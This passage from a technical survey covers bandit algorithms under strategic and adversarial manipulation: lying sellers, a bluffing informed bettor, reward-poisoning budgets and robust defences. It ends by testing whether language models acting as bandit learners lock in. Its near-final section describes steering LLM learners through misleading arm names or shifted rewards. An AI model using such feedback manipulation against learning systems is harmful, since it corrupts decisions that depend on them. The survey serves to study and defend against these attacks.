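The rewards reveal the exaggeration, since a product with a perfect fit for everyone should earn 0.8 every time. The learner can punish sellers for the difference. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a grim trigger, a strategy from the theory of repeated games in which a player cooperates until the other side cheats and then never cooperates again. Their first mechanism is for a learner who knows how features translate into rewards. It plays the arm with the highest reported value and drops that arm for good if

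total reported value > total reward received + 2√(n log T),

where n is the arm's number of plays. The last term allows for bad luck, so the probability that the learner drops an honest seller is at most about 1/T².

In the example, a seller who always reports a perfect fit exaggerates by 0.25 on average. With T = 10,000 and no noise, the learner drops this seller after about 590 plays. A more cautious seller can exaggerate less and last longer, but its total exaggeration over n plays can't grow much beyond √(n log T). A seller can gain only about √T plays by lying, so honest reporting is an approximate equilibrium.

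When the learner doesn't know the reward weights, false features also bias its estimates of them. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this problem by not trying to learn the true weights. The learner fits separate weights for each arm to that arm's own reports and rewards, so no arm can affect another's record. It then adds up the cautious predictions it made for an arm in each round and drops the arm if they exceed the rewards by too much. It has to use the original predictions because the latest weights fit the past rewards as closely as possible and would hide the discrepancy.

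If the sellers are honest, regret over T rounds is of order d√(KT) for d features and K arms, ignoring logarithmic factors. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove a bound for every Nash equilibrium, but it is larger by a factor of K². With five arms, five features, 10,000 rounds and the unspecified constant set to 1, the second bound is about 257,000, although regret can't exceed 10,000. It guarantees only that regret is eventually sublinear.

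Simulations of the same size, in which the sellers changed their reported features after each of 20 games to win more plays, are more informative. LinUCB did better than the grim trigger mechanism at first, when all the sellers were honest. By the last game, LinUCB did almost as badly as random choice, while the mechanism's regret had barely changed. Sellers still misreported their features under the mechanism, but this had little effect on which arms it chose.

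Both guarantees assume that sellers never make their arms look worse than they are, but Kleine Buening and colleagues give a counterexample. A seller whose arm is best only half the time can sometimes understate its value and so imitate an arm that is always best. The learner can't tell the two cases apart without strong assumptions about the noise. Dropping an arm also hurts the learner, because that arm may be best for some later visitors.

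### A bettor who misleads the market maker

The manipulator can also be a customer. In spread betting on sport, a market maker quotes a line, such as a winning margin of six points, and customers bet that the result will be above or below it. Yifan Feng's *Active Learning in Marketplaces and Online Platforms* (2020) analyses such a market in a chapter based on joint work with Birge, Keskin and Schultz. A different Feng studied self-promoting arms. Each possible line is an arm, and the market maker learns about the event from the bets.

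A customer who stakes 1 wins 1 − c or loses 1, where c is the commission. The result has one of two possible medians, and the market maker doesn't know which. Each ordinary bettor draws an estimate from the true distribution of results and bets above the line if the estimate is above it. The best line is the true median, where the market maker earns c/2 per bet on average and no one can profit by knowing more.

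One bettor knows the true median and can bet as often as they like, and the market maker can't tell them apart from the others. The market maker follows a Bayesian policy. It updates the odds on the two medians by Bayes' rule, as if every bet came from an ordinary bettor, and sets the line as a fixed function of those odds.

Suppose the possible medians are 0 and 1, results are normally distributed around the median with standard deviation 1, the commission is 10%, and the true median is 1. The informed bettor first bets below the line ten times. These bets cost at most about 7 and lower the market maker's odds on the true median from even to less than 1 in 3,000, so the market maker sets the line very close to 0.

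With the line at 0, the result will be above it with probability 0.84. A bet above the line earns the informed bettor 0.60 on average, and a bet below loses 0.70. The two kinds of bet have different effects on the market maker's belief:

- A bet above multiplies the odds on the true median by 1.68, the ratio of 0.84 to 0.5.
- A bet below multiplies them by 0.32, the ratio of 0.16 to 0.5.

If the informed bettor repeatedly places two bets above and one below, each group of three multiplies the odds by about 0.90, so the market maker becomes more and more certain of the wrong median. The bettor earns about 0.50 from every three bets. Over a thousand bets, the bettor takes about 166 from a market maker who should have earned 50. In this example, the strategy works for any commission below about 40%.

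Yifan Feng proves that, when the commission is small enough, every Bayesian policy of this kind has linear regret. The market maker has plenty of data but misreads it, and becomes certain of the wrong median. This differs from Rothschild's incomplete learning and from the uninformative price that trapped the seller of Harrison and colleagues, because every line in the betting market distinguishes the two medians. Without the informed bettor, the line approaches the true median exponentially fast under many simple Bayesian policies, including the one that maximises immediate profit, and total regret stays bounded.

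Regret depends on how much of the betting the informed bettor controls. If the bettor can place at most K bets, a Bayesian policy has regret of order min(K, T), so linear regret requires manipulation proportional to T, as with self-promoting arms. If ordinary bettors bet first with some probability, regret is still linear when that probability is low but bounded when it is high. In the example, with almost no commission, the informed bettor's strategy stops being profitable once ordinary bettors place more than about 55% of the bets.

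### How a slower line removes the incentive to bluff

Bayes' rule gives a bet below a line of 0 more than twice the weight of a bet above it. This is correct for ordinary bettors, but it means that one losing bet can cancel the effect of two winning ones. Yifan Feng's inertial policy removes this advantage by counting all bets equally. It keeps a count Z, the number of bets above the line minus the number below. When Z is a positive number z, the market maker sets the line so that, if the higher median is correct, the result falls below the line with probability 1/2 − ρ(z), where

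ρ(z) = 1/(r₀ + rz).

The constant r₀ makes the line start halfway between the medians, and r controls how fast it moves. The policy is the mirror image for negative counts. In the example with r = 0.165, the line starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.63 when Z reaches 10, to 0.88 at 100 and to 0.99 at 1,000.

Placing two bets above for each one below now pushes the line up, towards the true median. To hold it down, the informed bettor has to place at least as many losing bets as winning ones. At any given line, a losing bet and a winning bet together lose the commission c on average. The losing bet moves the line slightly, so the next winning bet is worth a little more, but this gain is less than c if the line moves slowly enough. The line therefore has to move more slowly when the commission is smaller.

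Yifan Feng proves that, for small enough r, the informed bettor never bluffs. They bet honestly while the line is far enough on the wrong side, which helps correct it, and otherwise stay out. Their total profit stays finite however long the market lasts, and the line converges to the true median.

The market maker's regret is of order log T. When the line is close to the true median, the average step in Z per bet is 2ρ(Z), which shrinks like 1/Z, so Z grows like √t. The loss per bet is proportional to ρ(Z)², or roughly 1/t, and these losses add up to order log T. Without an informed bettor, a Bayesian policy has bounded regret, so this growth comes from protecting against one. If ρ shrinks much faster, the line never settles. Under mild conditions, regret is unbounded for every choice of ρ when the commission is high enough to keep the informed bettor out. Yifan Feng conjectures that no policy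 can achieve bounded regret.

The inertial policy's protection relies on the bettor wanting to make money. A bettor who could cause linear regret only by losing a fixed amount per bet would rather stop. Someone willing to pay for the damage could still keep the line in the wrong place by placing enough losing bets. The policy therefore doesn't protect against an outside attacker of the kind Jun and colleagues studied, for whom the value of an attack has no such limit.

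Manipulators who value the present over the future are easier to handle. In *Learning to Lead*, Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025) consider a learner (the principal) who deals with the same agent in every round, as a firm deals with a contractor. The agent has private information that changes from round to round and may misreport it to influence the principal's later decisions. In their method, the principal waits before using what it has learned, so any gain from a lie comes late and the agent discounts it. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a delay of 100 rounds, a future gain of 1 is worth about 0.00003 to the agent today. The agent therefore behaves almost as if only the current round mattered, and the principal's regret is of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The manipulator's impatience helps the learner here, whereas the learner's own impatience causes lock-in in Rothschild's pricing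 problem. The spread-betting model has no discounting, so a delay alone wouldn't remove the informed bettor's incentive to manipulate.

### When the learner doesn't know how people will respond

Self-interest can cause linear regret even if nobody tries to mislead the learner. In *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals*, Liu, Maiti and colleagues (2025) study a principal who can't choose an arm directly but can offer to pay each arriving agent for choosing a particular one. Each agent takes the option that is best for them in that round, like a shopper responding to a discount.

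In their example, three options are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the principal. Of the people who arrive, 40% prefer the option worth 0 and 60% prefer the one worth 0.5. Anyone will switch to the option worth 1 for a payment above some amount Δ between 0.70 and 0.71. At exactly Δ, everyone is indifferent, but only the first group switches.

| Payment offered | What people do | Principal's average gain |
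|---|---|---|
| Below Δ | Nobody switches | at most 0.30 |
| Exactly Δ | Only the first group switches | at least 0.416 |
| Above Δ | Everybody switches | at most 0.30 |

The principal has to find Δ exactly, because any wrong payment, even one off by a billionth, loses at least 0.116 per round. The principal can tell from people's choices whether an offer was too high or too low, so it can narrow the range as far as it likes, but in general it never reaches the exact value. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, some value of Δ leads to linear regret.

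This failure differs from lock-in because the principal can keep trying new payments forever. It also depends on payments varying continuously and people reacting to the smallest difference. If payments had to be in whole cents, the principal would have finitely many options, and an algorithm such as Exp3 would have sublinear regret against the best of them.

Liu and colleagues give two other conditions under which sublinear regret is possible. If the principal knows how each type of person responds to every payment, but not who will arrive next, regret is at most of order K√T, apart from logarithmic factors, where K is the number of types. If the responses are unknown but the probability of each choice changes gradually with the payment, regret is of order (LN)^(1/3) T^(2/3) for N options, where L limits how fast the probabilities can change. In both settings, people can arrive in any order.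 They prove nearly matching lower bounds for both settings when the principal can pay for only one option at a time.

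## What protects an algorithm from manipulated feedback, and what does the protection cost?

Truthful mechanisms and slow-moving prices work because the manipulator wants a profit. If an attacker will accept a loss just to do damage, the algorithm has to cope with false records. Researchers usually limit the total change the attacker can make to the recorded rewards to a manipulation budget C, and study how regret grows with C.

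No algorithm that relies only on recorded rewards can guarantee regret below the order of C, the attacker's budget. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) shows this with an example in which one arm has reward 1, the other has reward 0, and the attacker makes them look identical for the first C rounds. The learner can only guess during those rounds, so it loses C/2 on average. A budget proportional to T can therefore always cause linear regret. The best guarantee a defence can offer is regret of order C plus a term sublinear in T, which *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) describes as the standard benchmark.

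### How many tries outlast a budget

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and arm B with probability 0.5, as before, and an attacker with a budget of 1,000 changes records A's successes as failures. The budget runs out after about 1,430 tries of A. Later results are recorded correctly, so after n tries A's average is about 0.7 − 1,000/n, which passes 0.5 at n = 5,000. In general, the algorithm must try a suppressed arm about C/Δ times to overcome a budget of C, where Δ is the gap between the arms' average rewards, plus enough times to average out chance.

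If nobody is manipulating the feedback and the arm really is bad, each try adds Δ to the regret, so C/Δ tries add C. Protecting against a manipulation budget of C therefore adds about C to the regret for each doubtful arm, regardless of the gap Δ.

Lykouris and colleagues build this insurance into active arm elimination, an older algorithm that plays all arms in turn and drops an arm for good once its confidence interval lies entirely below another's. They widen each interval from √(L/n) to √(L/n) + C/n on either side of the average, where n is the arm's number of plays and L = log(2KT/δ) for K arms. An attacker can move an average of n results by at most C/n, so the learner keeps the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ. For A and B, a million rounds and δ = 1%, rough calculations give:

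| Allowance for C in the intervals | Loss if nobody manipulates | Manipulation that makes the learner drop A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 220 |
| 100 | 740 | 660 |
| 1,000 | 3,100 | 3,700 |
| 10,000 | 23,000 | 31,000 |

A learner that drops A loses nearly 200,000 over the million rounds. The defence works only if the allowance is large enough. Once the attacker's total manipulation exceeds the amount in the last column, the learner never tries A again and its regret grows linearly.

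### Retrying at a fixed rate

A learner can also keep playing every arm. One of Zuo's defences is epsilon-greedy with a fixed ε, which gives every arm except the current favourite the same probability ρ in each round. If ρ = 0.025, the learner takes 200,000 rounds to play A the 5,000 times needed to outlast a budget of 1,000, and it loses about 39,000 in that time. After that, it keeps losing 0.005 per round because it still plays B in 2.5% of rounds.

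A higher ρ shortens the recovery but increases the regret from retrying, which continues for the whole horizon. The attack adds roughly C/ρ to the learner's regret, and the retrying adds ρΔT. With C = 1,000, Δ = 0.2 and a million rounds, the two are equal at about ρ = 0.07, where each is about 14,000. Choosing ρ this way requires knowing C.

Zuo keeps ρ constant instead and accepts linear regret with a small slope. As long as C is sublinear in T, the learner is guaranteed at least a share 1 − ε of the best possible reward, minus a sublinear term. With two arms, ρ = 0.025 corresponds to ε = 5%. In the example, the total loss is about 43,000, or 6% of the best possible reward of 700,000. It exceeds 5% because the sublinear term still matters at a million rounds.

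The same guarantee holds for quantal response, a rule from behavioural economics. The learner divides each arm's average by the best arm's average and plays each arm with probability proportional to e^(λ × that ratio). Since the ratio can't fall below 0, even the worst-looking arm keeps a fixed minimum probability. In Zuo's simulations of both rules, with two arms, 100,000 rounds and a budget of 1,000, learners that explored more found the best arm sooner but lost more in the long run.

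These rules fail against a budget proportional to T, and the proportion can be small. With ρ = 0.025, the learner tries A 25,000 times in a million rounds, so an attacker who lowers each result from A by slightly more than 0.2 can keep the learner from settling on A with a total reduction of about 5,000, or 0.5% of T.

### Layers that run at different speeds

Protection can add less regret if the attacker has to act before knowing which arm the learner will play. Lykouris and colleagues study this case. In each round, the attacker sees the learner's probability of playing each arm and decides how to change each arm's reward before the learner draws an arm. C adds up the largest change to any arm's reward in each round, whether or not the learner plays that arm.

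Suppose the learner runs a second copy of its algorithm in a random 1/C of the rounds. The attacker can't tell which rounds these will be, so the copy receives only about 1 unit of false data on average, and with probability 1 − δ at most ln(1/δ) + 3. It learns slowly but almost honestly. Since the learner may not know C, Lykouris and colleagues run about log₂ T copies, called layers:

1. In each round, the learner picks layer 1 with probability 1/2, layer 2 with probability 1/4, layer 3 with probability 1/8, and so on.
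2. The chosen layer runs active arm elimination on its own data, playing whichever of its remaining arms it has tried least.
3. When a layer drops an arm, all faster layers drop it too.
4. If the chosen layer has no arms left, the learner plays an arm from the fastest layer that still has one.

Suppose a learner chooses between A and B for a million rounds, and an attacker with a budget of 2,000 sets A's reward to 0 in every round until the budget runs out. The budget lasts about 2,860 rounds, because each round uses 0.7 of it on average, even when the learner plays B. With Lykouris and colleagues' intervals and δ = 1%, layer 1 drops A after trying it about 550 times. Layer 2 has recorded only about 360 false results for A when the attack ends, too few to drop it.

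Genuine results then gradually outweigh the false ones. Layer 2 drops B after about 5,000 tries of each arm, near round 40,000. Layer 1 must then drop B too, which leaves it with no arms, so the learner plays A instead. By then the learner has lost about 6,000, and it loses about 3,000 more while the slower layers test B separately. With a single layer, the loss would have been nearly 200,000.

Without any manipulation, the layers together lose about 4,700 on this problem, compared with 560 for one layer alone. The general bound on regret is of order

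the sum over inferior arms of (K C log(KT/δ) + log T) / Δ × log(KT/δ),

where Δ is each arm's own gap. The logarithms are a modest price on honest data, but C is multiplied by K/Δ, so the bound is far above the minimum of order C.

The method depends on the attacker not knowing the draw. An attacker who sees each choice can wait until the learner plays A before manipulating the feedback. After layer 1 has dropped A, every play of A comes from a slower layer, so the attacker wastes none of its budget. By the same rough calculation, the attacker needs about 380 units to make each layer drop A, or at most about 7,700 for all 20 layers. This total grows only like log² T, but the resulting regret is linear.

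### Giving poor arms recourse

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) replaces the layers with a single algorithm, BARBAR, that never drops an arm. BARBAR divides the horizon into epochs, each roughly four times as long as the last. At the start of an epoch, it estimates each arm's gap using only data from the previous epoch. It gives each arm about λ/(estimated gap)² plays, where λ is a logarithmic factor, and spreads these plays randomly over the epoch. The estimated gap in epoch m is at least 2^(−m), which limits how often BARBAR plays even the best arm.

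An arm with gap Δ needs about 1/Δ² plays to confirm that it is worse. Each play costs Δ, so retrying the arm costs about 1/Δ per epoch, apart from λ. There are at most log₂ T epochs, so the price of retrying on honest data is about one extra logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, regret is of order

K C + the sum over inferior arms of (log T / Δ) × log((K/δ) log T).

Spreading plays randomly across an epoch protects rarely tried arms. Suppose an epoch has 100,000 rounds, arm A is played in 1% of them, and the attacker can change rewards by a total of 1,000. If the attacker must act before each draw, only about 1% of that total, or 10, falls on A's 1,000 plays, which moves A's average by 0.01. If the attacker acts after the draw, the full 1,000 can fall on A's plays, enough to turn every result into a 0.

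BARBAR also ranks the arms using only the latest epoch's results. Gupta and colleagues consider K arms, one with reward 1 and the rest with reward 0. The attacker uses the whole budget to make the good arm return 0 for one epoch. All arms then look equal, so in the next epoch BARBAR plays each of them on the order of C times and incurs regret on the order of (K − 1)C. That epoch's results are not manipulated, so they restore the correct ranking.

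The factor K arises because the false data make the next epoch K times longer. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) removes this factor by fixing the epoch lengths in advance and giving all leftover plays to the arm that looked best. Its algorithm, BARBAT, has regret of order C plus the sum of log² T / Δ, plus a term that doesn't grow with T. BARBAT doesn't require C or T as inputs.

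Hu and Chen compare BARBAT with follow-the-regularized-leader methods, which solve an optimization problem in each round to set the arms' probabilities. Those methods achieve a regret bound of C plus the sum of log T / Δ, but they require more computation and are hard to adapt to learners that update rarely. BARBAT can handle rare updates, but its regret bound gets worse. If the learner processes its data in only M batches, the C in the bound becomes C × T^(1/(M+3)). With three batches and a million rounds, this multiplies C by ten.

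All these bounds assume that the attacker chooses the corruption before the algorithm draws an arm. If the attacker can choose it after seeing the arm, BARBAR and BARBAT can have linear regret even when C is sublinear.

### How these bounds fit with the cheap attacks

In an earlier example, a total change of 76 kept UCB on B for nearly a million rounds. This doesn't contradict the guarantee of order-C regret that some algorithms have, because UCB isn't one of them and the attacker saw each choice. Against a learner that always gives A some chance of being drawn, an attacker who acts before the draw has to falsify A's result in every round to keep it at 0, which takes a total change of 700,000 over a million rounds.

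An attacker who must act before the algorithm chooses an arm is at no disadvantage against UCB. Lykouris and colleagues point out that the attacker can predict which arm a deterministic algorithm like UCB will play, and falsify the best arm's reward only in rounds when the algorithm will play it. Making the attacker act first therefore protects only algorithms that randomize.

Rejecting impossible values helps a little. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proves that when rewards must lie between 0 and 1, UCB plays every arm at least log(t/2) times by round t, for large enough t, whatever rewards it records. An attacker therefore has to falsify A's results repeatedly, which takes a budget of order log T. Without the limit, as Zuo showed, about √(log T) is enough, and both budgets are tiny compared with T.

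The attacks on low-regret algorithms showed that an attacker who sees which arm the learner draws can force linear regret with a total manipulation of only order R, where R is the learner's regret without manipulation. In linear bandits with d features, *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2022) proves that a total of order R/d is enough.

To withstand a manipulation budget of C, a learner must therefore incur regret of at least order C even when nobody is manipulating the feedback. Active arm elimination with a wide allowance for manipulation does this, but an operator who doesn't know C has to guess the allowance. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) treats both known and unknown C, for an attacker who sees the arm and the noise. According to Rangi and colleagues, its algorithm has regret of order √T + C log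 T when C is known, and an additional C² term when it isn't. That additional term reaches T when C = √T.

The attacks of Ma and Zhou succeed against every algorithm with sublinear regret and need only a sublinear budget. This is compatible with the defences because the attacker chooses the budget after the learner has chosen its algorithm. A learner that knows a sublinear budget in advance can choose an algorithm that keeps regret sublinear, but some larger sublinear budget will defeat that algorithm. In the table above, an allowance of √T = 1,000 fails against a budget of T^0.6 (about 4,000). Raising the allowance to T^0.6 would protect against that budget but not against one of T^0.7 (about 16,000).

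### Many arms and shared features

An attacker who sees which arm was drawn can also do more damage when there are more arms. With d unrelated arms, the attacker uses up its budget C only when the learner plays the best one. The learner doesn't know which arm's rewards are false, so it has to play each arm enough times that an attack on it would exhaust the budget, and its regret is at least of order dC. The same lower bound applies to linear bandits with d features, which include unrelated arms as a special case.

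*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) matches it, apart from logarithmic factors, even when the true rewards also change over time. The difficulty is that algorithms such as Exp3, like natural policy gradient, estimate rewards by dividing each recorded reward by the probability of playing that arm. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, falsifying the reward by 1 shifts the estimate by 1,000. An attacker who acts before the arm is drawn rarely falsifies a round in which an unlikely arm is played, but one who acts after the draw can wait for such a round.

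Di and Gu's algorithm gives each arm a radius that never shrinks, and uses this radius instead of the arm's probability to limit how far one record can move an estimate. With K arms, regret is of order √(dT log K) + dC, up to logarithmic factors. For general sets of arms it is of order d√T + dC, which improves on an earlier bound of √(d³T) + dC. With d = 10 and a million rounds, the first term falls from about 32,000 to 10,000. The algorithm for general sets works through a list of arms whose length grows exponentially with d, and Di and Gu leave open whether an efficient algorithm can do as well. It also has to know the budget C, and regret can become linear again if the true budget is well above the assumed one.

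*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Yun, 2026) extends an efficient approach to rewards such as clicks, whose probability is a curved function of the features. When the learner has little earlier data on arms similar to the one in a record, it gives that record less weight. This reduces the influence of false records where they could do the most harm, and the learner doesn't have to identify which records are false. However, the lower weights mean that the learner needs more data on unfamiliar arms.

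The manipulation term in their regret bound is of order d(1 + κ)C, where κ is the inverse of the curve's smallest slope. With a standard logistic curve, the slope at a click rate of 1% is about 0.01, so κ is at least 100 if click rates can be that low. Their lower bound is only of order dC, so it isn't clear whether rare clicks make manipulation this much more harmful. Their main result again assumes that C is known.

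### Paying to check some rewards

Rangi and colleagues let the learner pay to see true rewards, through an audit or a secure channel, instead of relying only on the recorded ones. Their simplest algorithm, Secure-ETC, checks every reward while it explores, identifies the best arm with an error probability of 1/T, and then plays that arm for the rest of the T rounds. Falsifying later rewards has no effect because the learner no longer uses any feedback.

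For A and B over a million rounds, a learner using intervals that make no allowance for manipulation checks about 2,900 tries of each arm, or 0.6% of its rewards. It loses about 580, even if the attacker falsifies all the unchecked rewards. Rangi and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs at least about log T checks to restore regret of order log T. Their version of UCB, Secure-UCB, mixes checked exploration with ordinary play.

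The number of checks needed grows like 1/Δ² as the gap Δ shrinks, so a gap of 0.02 would require 290,000 tries of each arm. With a fixed number B of checks, or B/K per arm, the learner can't reliably detect a gap of about √(K/B), and against an unlimited attacker it can lose that much in every round. For some problems, regret over T rounds is therefore at least of order T√(K/B). If each check counts as one unit of regret, the total of regret and checks is at least of order T^(2/3), or about 10,000 for a million rounds.

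Checks can also limit the damage when the attacker's budget is finite. Secure-BARBAR checks the first B/K plays of each arm, then runs BARBAR, but pulls an epoch's average back towards the checked average whenever the two differ by too much. Apart from logarithmic factors, this replaces the total manipulation C in BARBAR's bound with the smaller of C and T/√(B/K). With two arms, 10,000 checks and a million rounds, manipulation beyond about 14,000 doesn't raise the bound further.

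That result covers attackers who act before the draw. For attackers who act after it, Rangi and colleagues sketch a similar bound that requires a known C. They leave the case of an unknown C open.

Every version depends on the checked rewards being genuine, and Secure-ETC is the most vulnerable if they aren't. An attacker who can falsify them only needs to do so during the first 5,800 rounds. The learner then plays B for the rest of the million rounds, without using later rewards to correct the mistake.

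## Do language models lock in when they act as bandit learners?

The learners in earlier sections follow written rules, so a proof can establish whether they will return to a neglected arm. A large language model can play a bandit without any such rule. In each round, a program gives the model a description of the problem and a list of the arms chosen so far with their rewards, and prompts it to choose the next arm. The program plays that arm and adds the result to the list. The model's weights stay fixed, so everything it learns about the arms comes from the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. Whether the model retries an arm with a bad record depends on tendencies it acquired in training.

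### GPT-4 and the five buttons

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, ran the test on which several later ones build, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Their main problem has five arms that pay 1 or 0. The best arm pays with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4, and most runs last 100 rounds. Five two-way choices produce 32 prompt designs:

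- The arms are either buttons or advertisements.
- The prompt either hints at the need to explore or doesn't.
- It lists every past round, or only each arm's average and number of plays.
- The model names one arm, or gives a probability for each.
- It reasons in writing before it answers, or answers at once.

Average reward over 100 rounds is a poor measure of lock-in. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4's median reward was higher than UCB's, because the runs in which it found the best arm early did very well. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore counted suffix failures, runs in which the model never chooses the best arm after some round. The table shows how often the best arm was not chosen at all in the second half of a run, with ten runs for each GPT-4 prompt.

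| Learner | Suffix failures |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, plainest prompt | 50% |
| with written reasoning | 50% |
| with summarized history | 60% |
| with a hint to explore | 70% |
| with all three | 30% |
| with all three and a second reminder to reason | 0% |
| Greedy | 48% |
| UCB | 2% |
| Thompson sampling | 1% |

Two other GPT-4 prompts, which asked for probabilities, also had no suffix failures, but with them the model spread its choices too evenly across better and worse arms. Only the prompt in the sixth row avoided both problems. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4.

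With ten runs per prompt, the difference between 30% and 0% could be chance. In a follow-up with 40 runs of 200 rounds, the successful prompt had a suffix failure in 3% of runs (one run), compared with 12% (five runs) when it listed every round instead of a summary. With so few failures, this is weak evidence that the summary helps.

A suffix failure over 50 rounds also isn't proof of lock-in. Suppose epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 favours a worse arm. It tries the best of the five arms in 2% of rounds, so it has a 36% chance of missing that arm for 50 rounds in a row, although it is certain to return eventually. Over 250 rounds the chance is 0.6%. The longest test is therefore the most convincing. It ran GPT-4 with the plainest prompt 20 times for 500 rounds, and in more than 60% of those runs GPT-4 played the best arm only a few times.

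### Misreading the record

GPT-4 received accurate rewards, but it may have explored too little or misread its own history. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) separates these two explanations by removing the need to explore. The prompt lists the same number of past rewards for each of five arms, and the model has to name the arm with the highest average, so any wrong answer is a misreading.

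GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did badly on the puzzles, and they did worse when the histories were longer and the averages closer. GPT-5-mini answered every puzzle correctly. So some of GPT-4's lock-in probably came from poor arithmetic, which would explain why a ready-made summary seemed to help.

Language models have more trouble reading the history of past rounds when the best arm depends on context and the history has no short summary. With five arms, five features and 1,000 past rounds, GPT-4o picked the best arm at most about 60% of the time, even when a program first grouped similar cases for it. A simple linear regression did much better. In a puzzle with text descriptions and non-linear rewards, the regression was right only 70% of the time but still beat every setup of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

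Harris and Slivkins found the models more useful in problems with huge numbers of arms, such as choosing a title for a research abstract. The model proposes a shortlist, and an ordinary bandit algorithm chooses from it. The algorithm's guarantee against lock-in then covers only the shortlist. If the model leaves out the best option, the algorithm cannot choose it, whatever feedback it receives.

### Newer models still commit early

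*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple task that leaves the model little to misread. An agent sends arithmetic questions to one of two peer models, which answer correctly with probability 0.6 and 0.5. Its prompt shows how each peer has done and how often the agent has used it. Over 30 runs of 50 rounds, GPT-5, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B usually settled on one peer within the first few rounds and kept choosing it, even though it was often the worse one. UCB mostly ended up choosing the better peer.

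Fifty rounds are too few to tell these peers apart, because the gap of 0.1 reaches two standard errors only after about 200 tries of each. The agents therefore committed without good evidence, although choosing the worse peer every time would lose only five correct answers over the run. The experiment shows that GPT-5 committed prematurely, but not whether a longer run would undo this.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, have improved more at interpreting evidence than at gathering it. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. Presses earn nothing, so the score depends only on the final answer.

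Guiomar and colleagues then had a perfect reasoner answer from the evidence each player had collected. They attributed the perfect reasoner's shortfall from the best possible success rate to the player's button presses, and the rest of the player's shortfall to misreading the evidence. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the shortfall from misreading by 10.9 percentage points and the shortfall from poor presses by only 3.0. Several models read the evidence at least as well as humans, but every model chose its presses worse than humans did.

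This isn't direct evidence of lock-in. In this task, the best move is always to press the available button that currently looks most likely to be biased, so a player can lose by spreading presses too widely. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen.

In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025), more thinking generally led o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to explore uncertain arms more deliberately. But with four arms whose rewards changed over time, the models still explored this way much less than humans did.

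### When an arm's name outweighs its rewards

A language model is also given the arms' names. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) used three arms with mean rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In its main comparison the rewards had no noise, so trying each arm once was enough to identify the best one. The table gives regret when the arms are clothing recommendations, on a scale where 0 means always playing the best arm and 1 means always playing the worst. The misleading names are attached to the wrong arms. For example, "Highest" labels the arm with the lowest mean reward.

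| Learner | Random strings as names | Misleading ranks | Misleading clothing descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

UCB uses only the rewards, so names don't affect it. OLMo's score of 1.00 means it played the worst arm in every round of all ten runs. Misreading the rewards can't explain this, because OLMo had received rewards from only one arm. The name acted like a strong prior belief, and a learner with such a belief may never test it, like the Bayesian customers who never try the second product.

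Whoever names the arms can therefore steer some models without changing any rewards. Adding the same amount to every reward may also work. Austin and colleagues found that models explored much more after negative rewards than after positive ones, so an outsider who turned losses into gains this way might discourage exploration, as happens with natural policy gradient.

### Prompts, training and outside algorithms

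Telling a model to explore helps in some tests and not in others. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-4 with an explicit instruction had the lowest regret, while prompts that only implied the need to explore often led to early commitment. Austin and colleagues warned their models that names could mislead and told them to explore. These instructions usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were helpful, but the effect varied widely in size between models and tasks. In the larger multi-agent tests by Choi and colleagues, agents with such instructions often did worse than agents that picked a peer at random.

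Part of the problem is that models often don't act on what they write. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein et al., 2025) found that Gemma 2 models reasoned correctly about the task 87% of the time, but took the greedy action in 64% of those cases. Even the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, tried only about 65% of the ten arms in 50 rounds. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) also reports almost no correlation between a model's stated intention to explore and how much information its choices gained.

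Schmied and colleagues trained the models on bandit rewards with a policy-gradient method, a type of reinforcement learning that can itself lock in, as an earlier section described. The trained models explored more, but still suboptimally. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) compares this kind of training with training on examples from an expert. Models trained either way did equally well on familiar problems, but those trained with reinforcement learning did better on new ones.

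Another approach leaves the model alone and changes how a program picks from its answers. The usual setting for this is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, tested Llama 3.1 8B over 500 rounds:

| Method | Suffix failures | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, temperature 0 or 0.7 | 90% | 90 |
| Llama, temperature 1 | 85% | 87 |
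| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 0% | 35 |
| Llama with DORA | 0% | 29 |
| Greedy | 47% | 49 |
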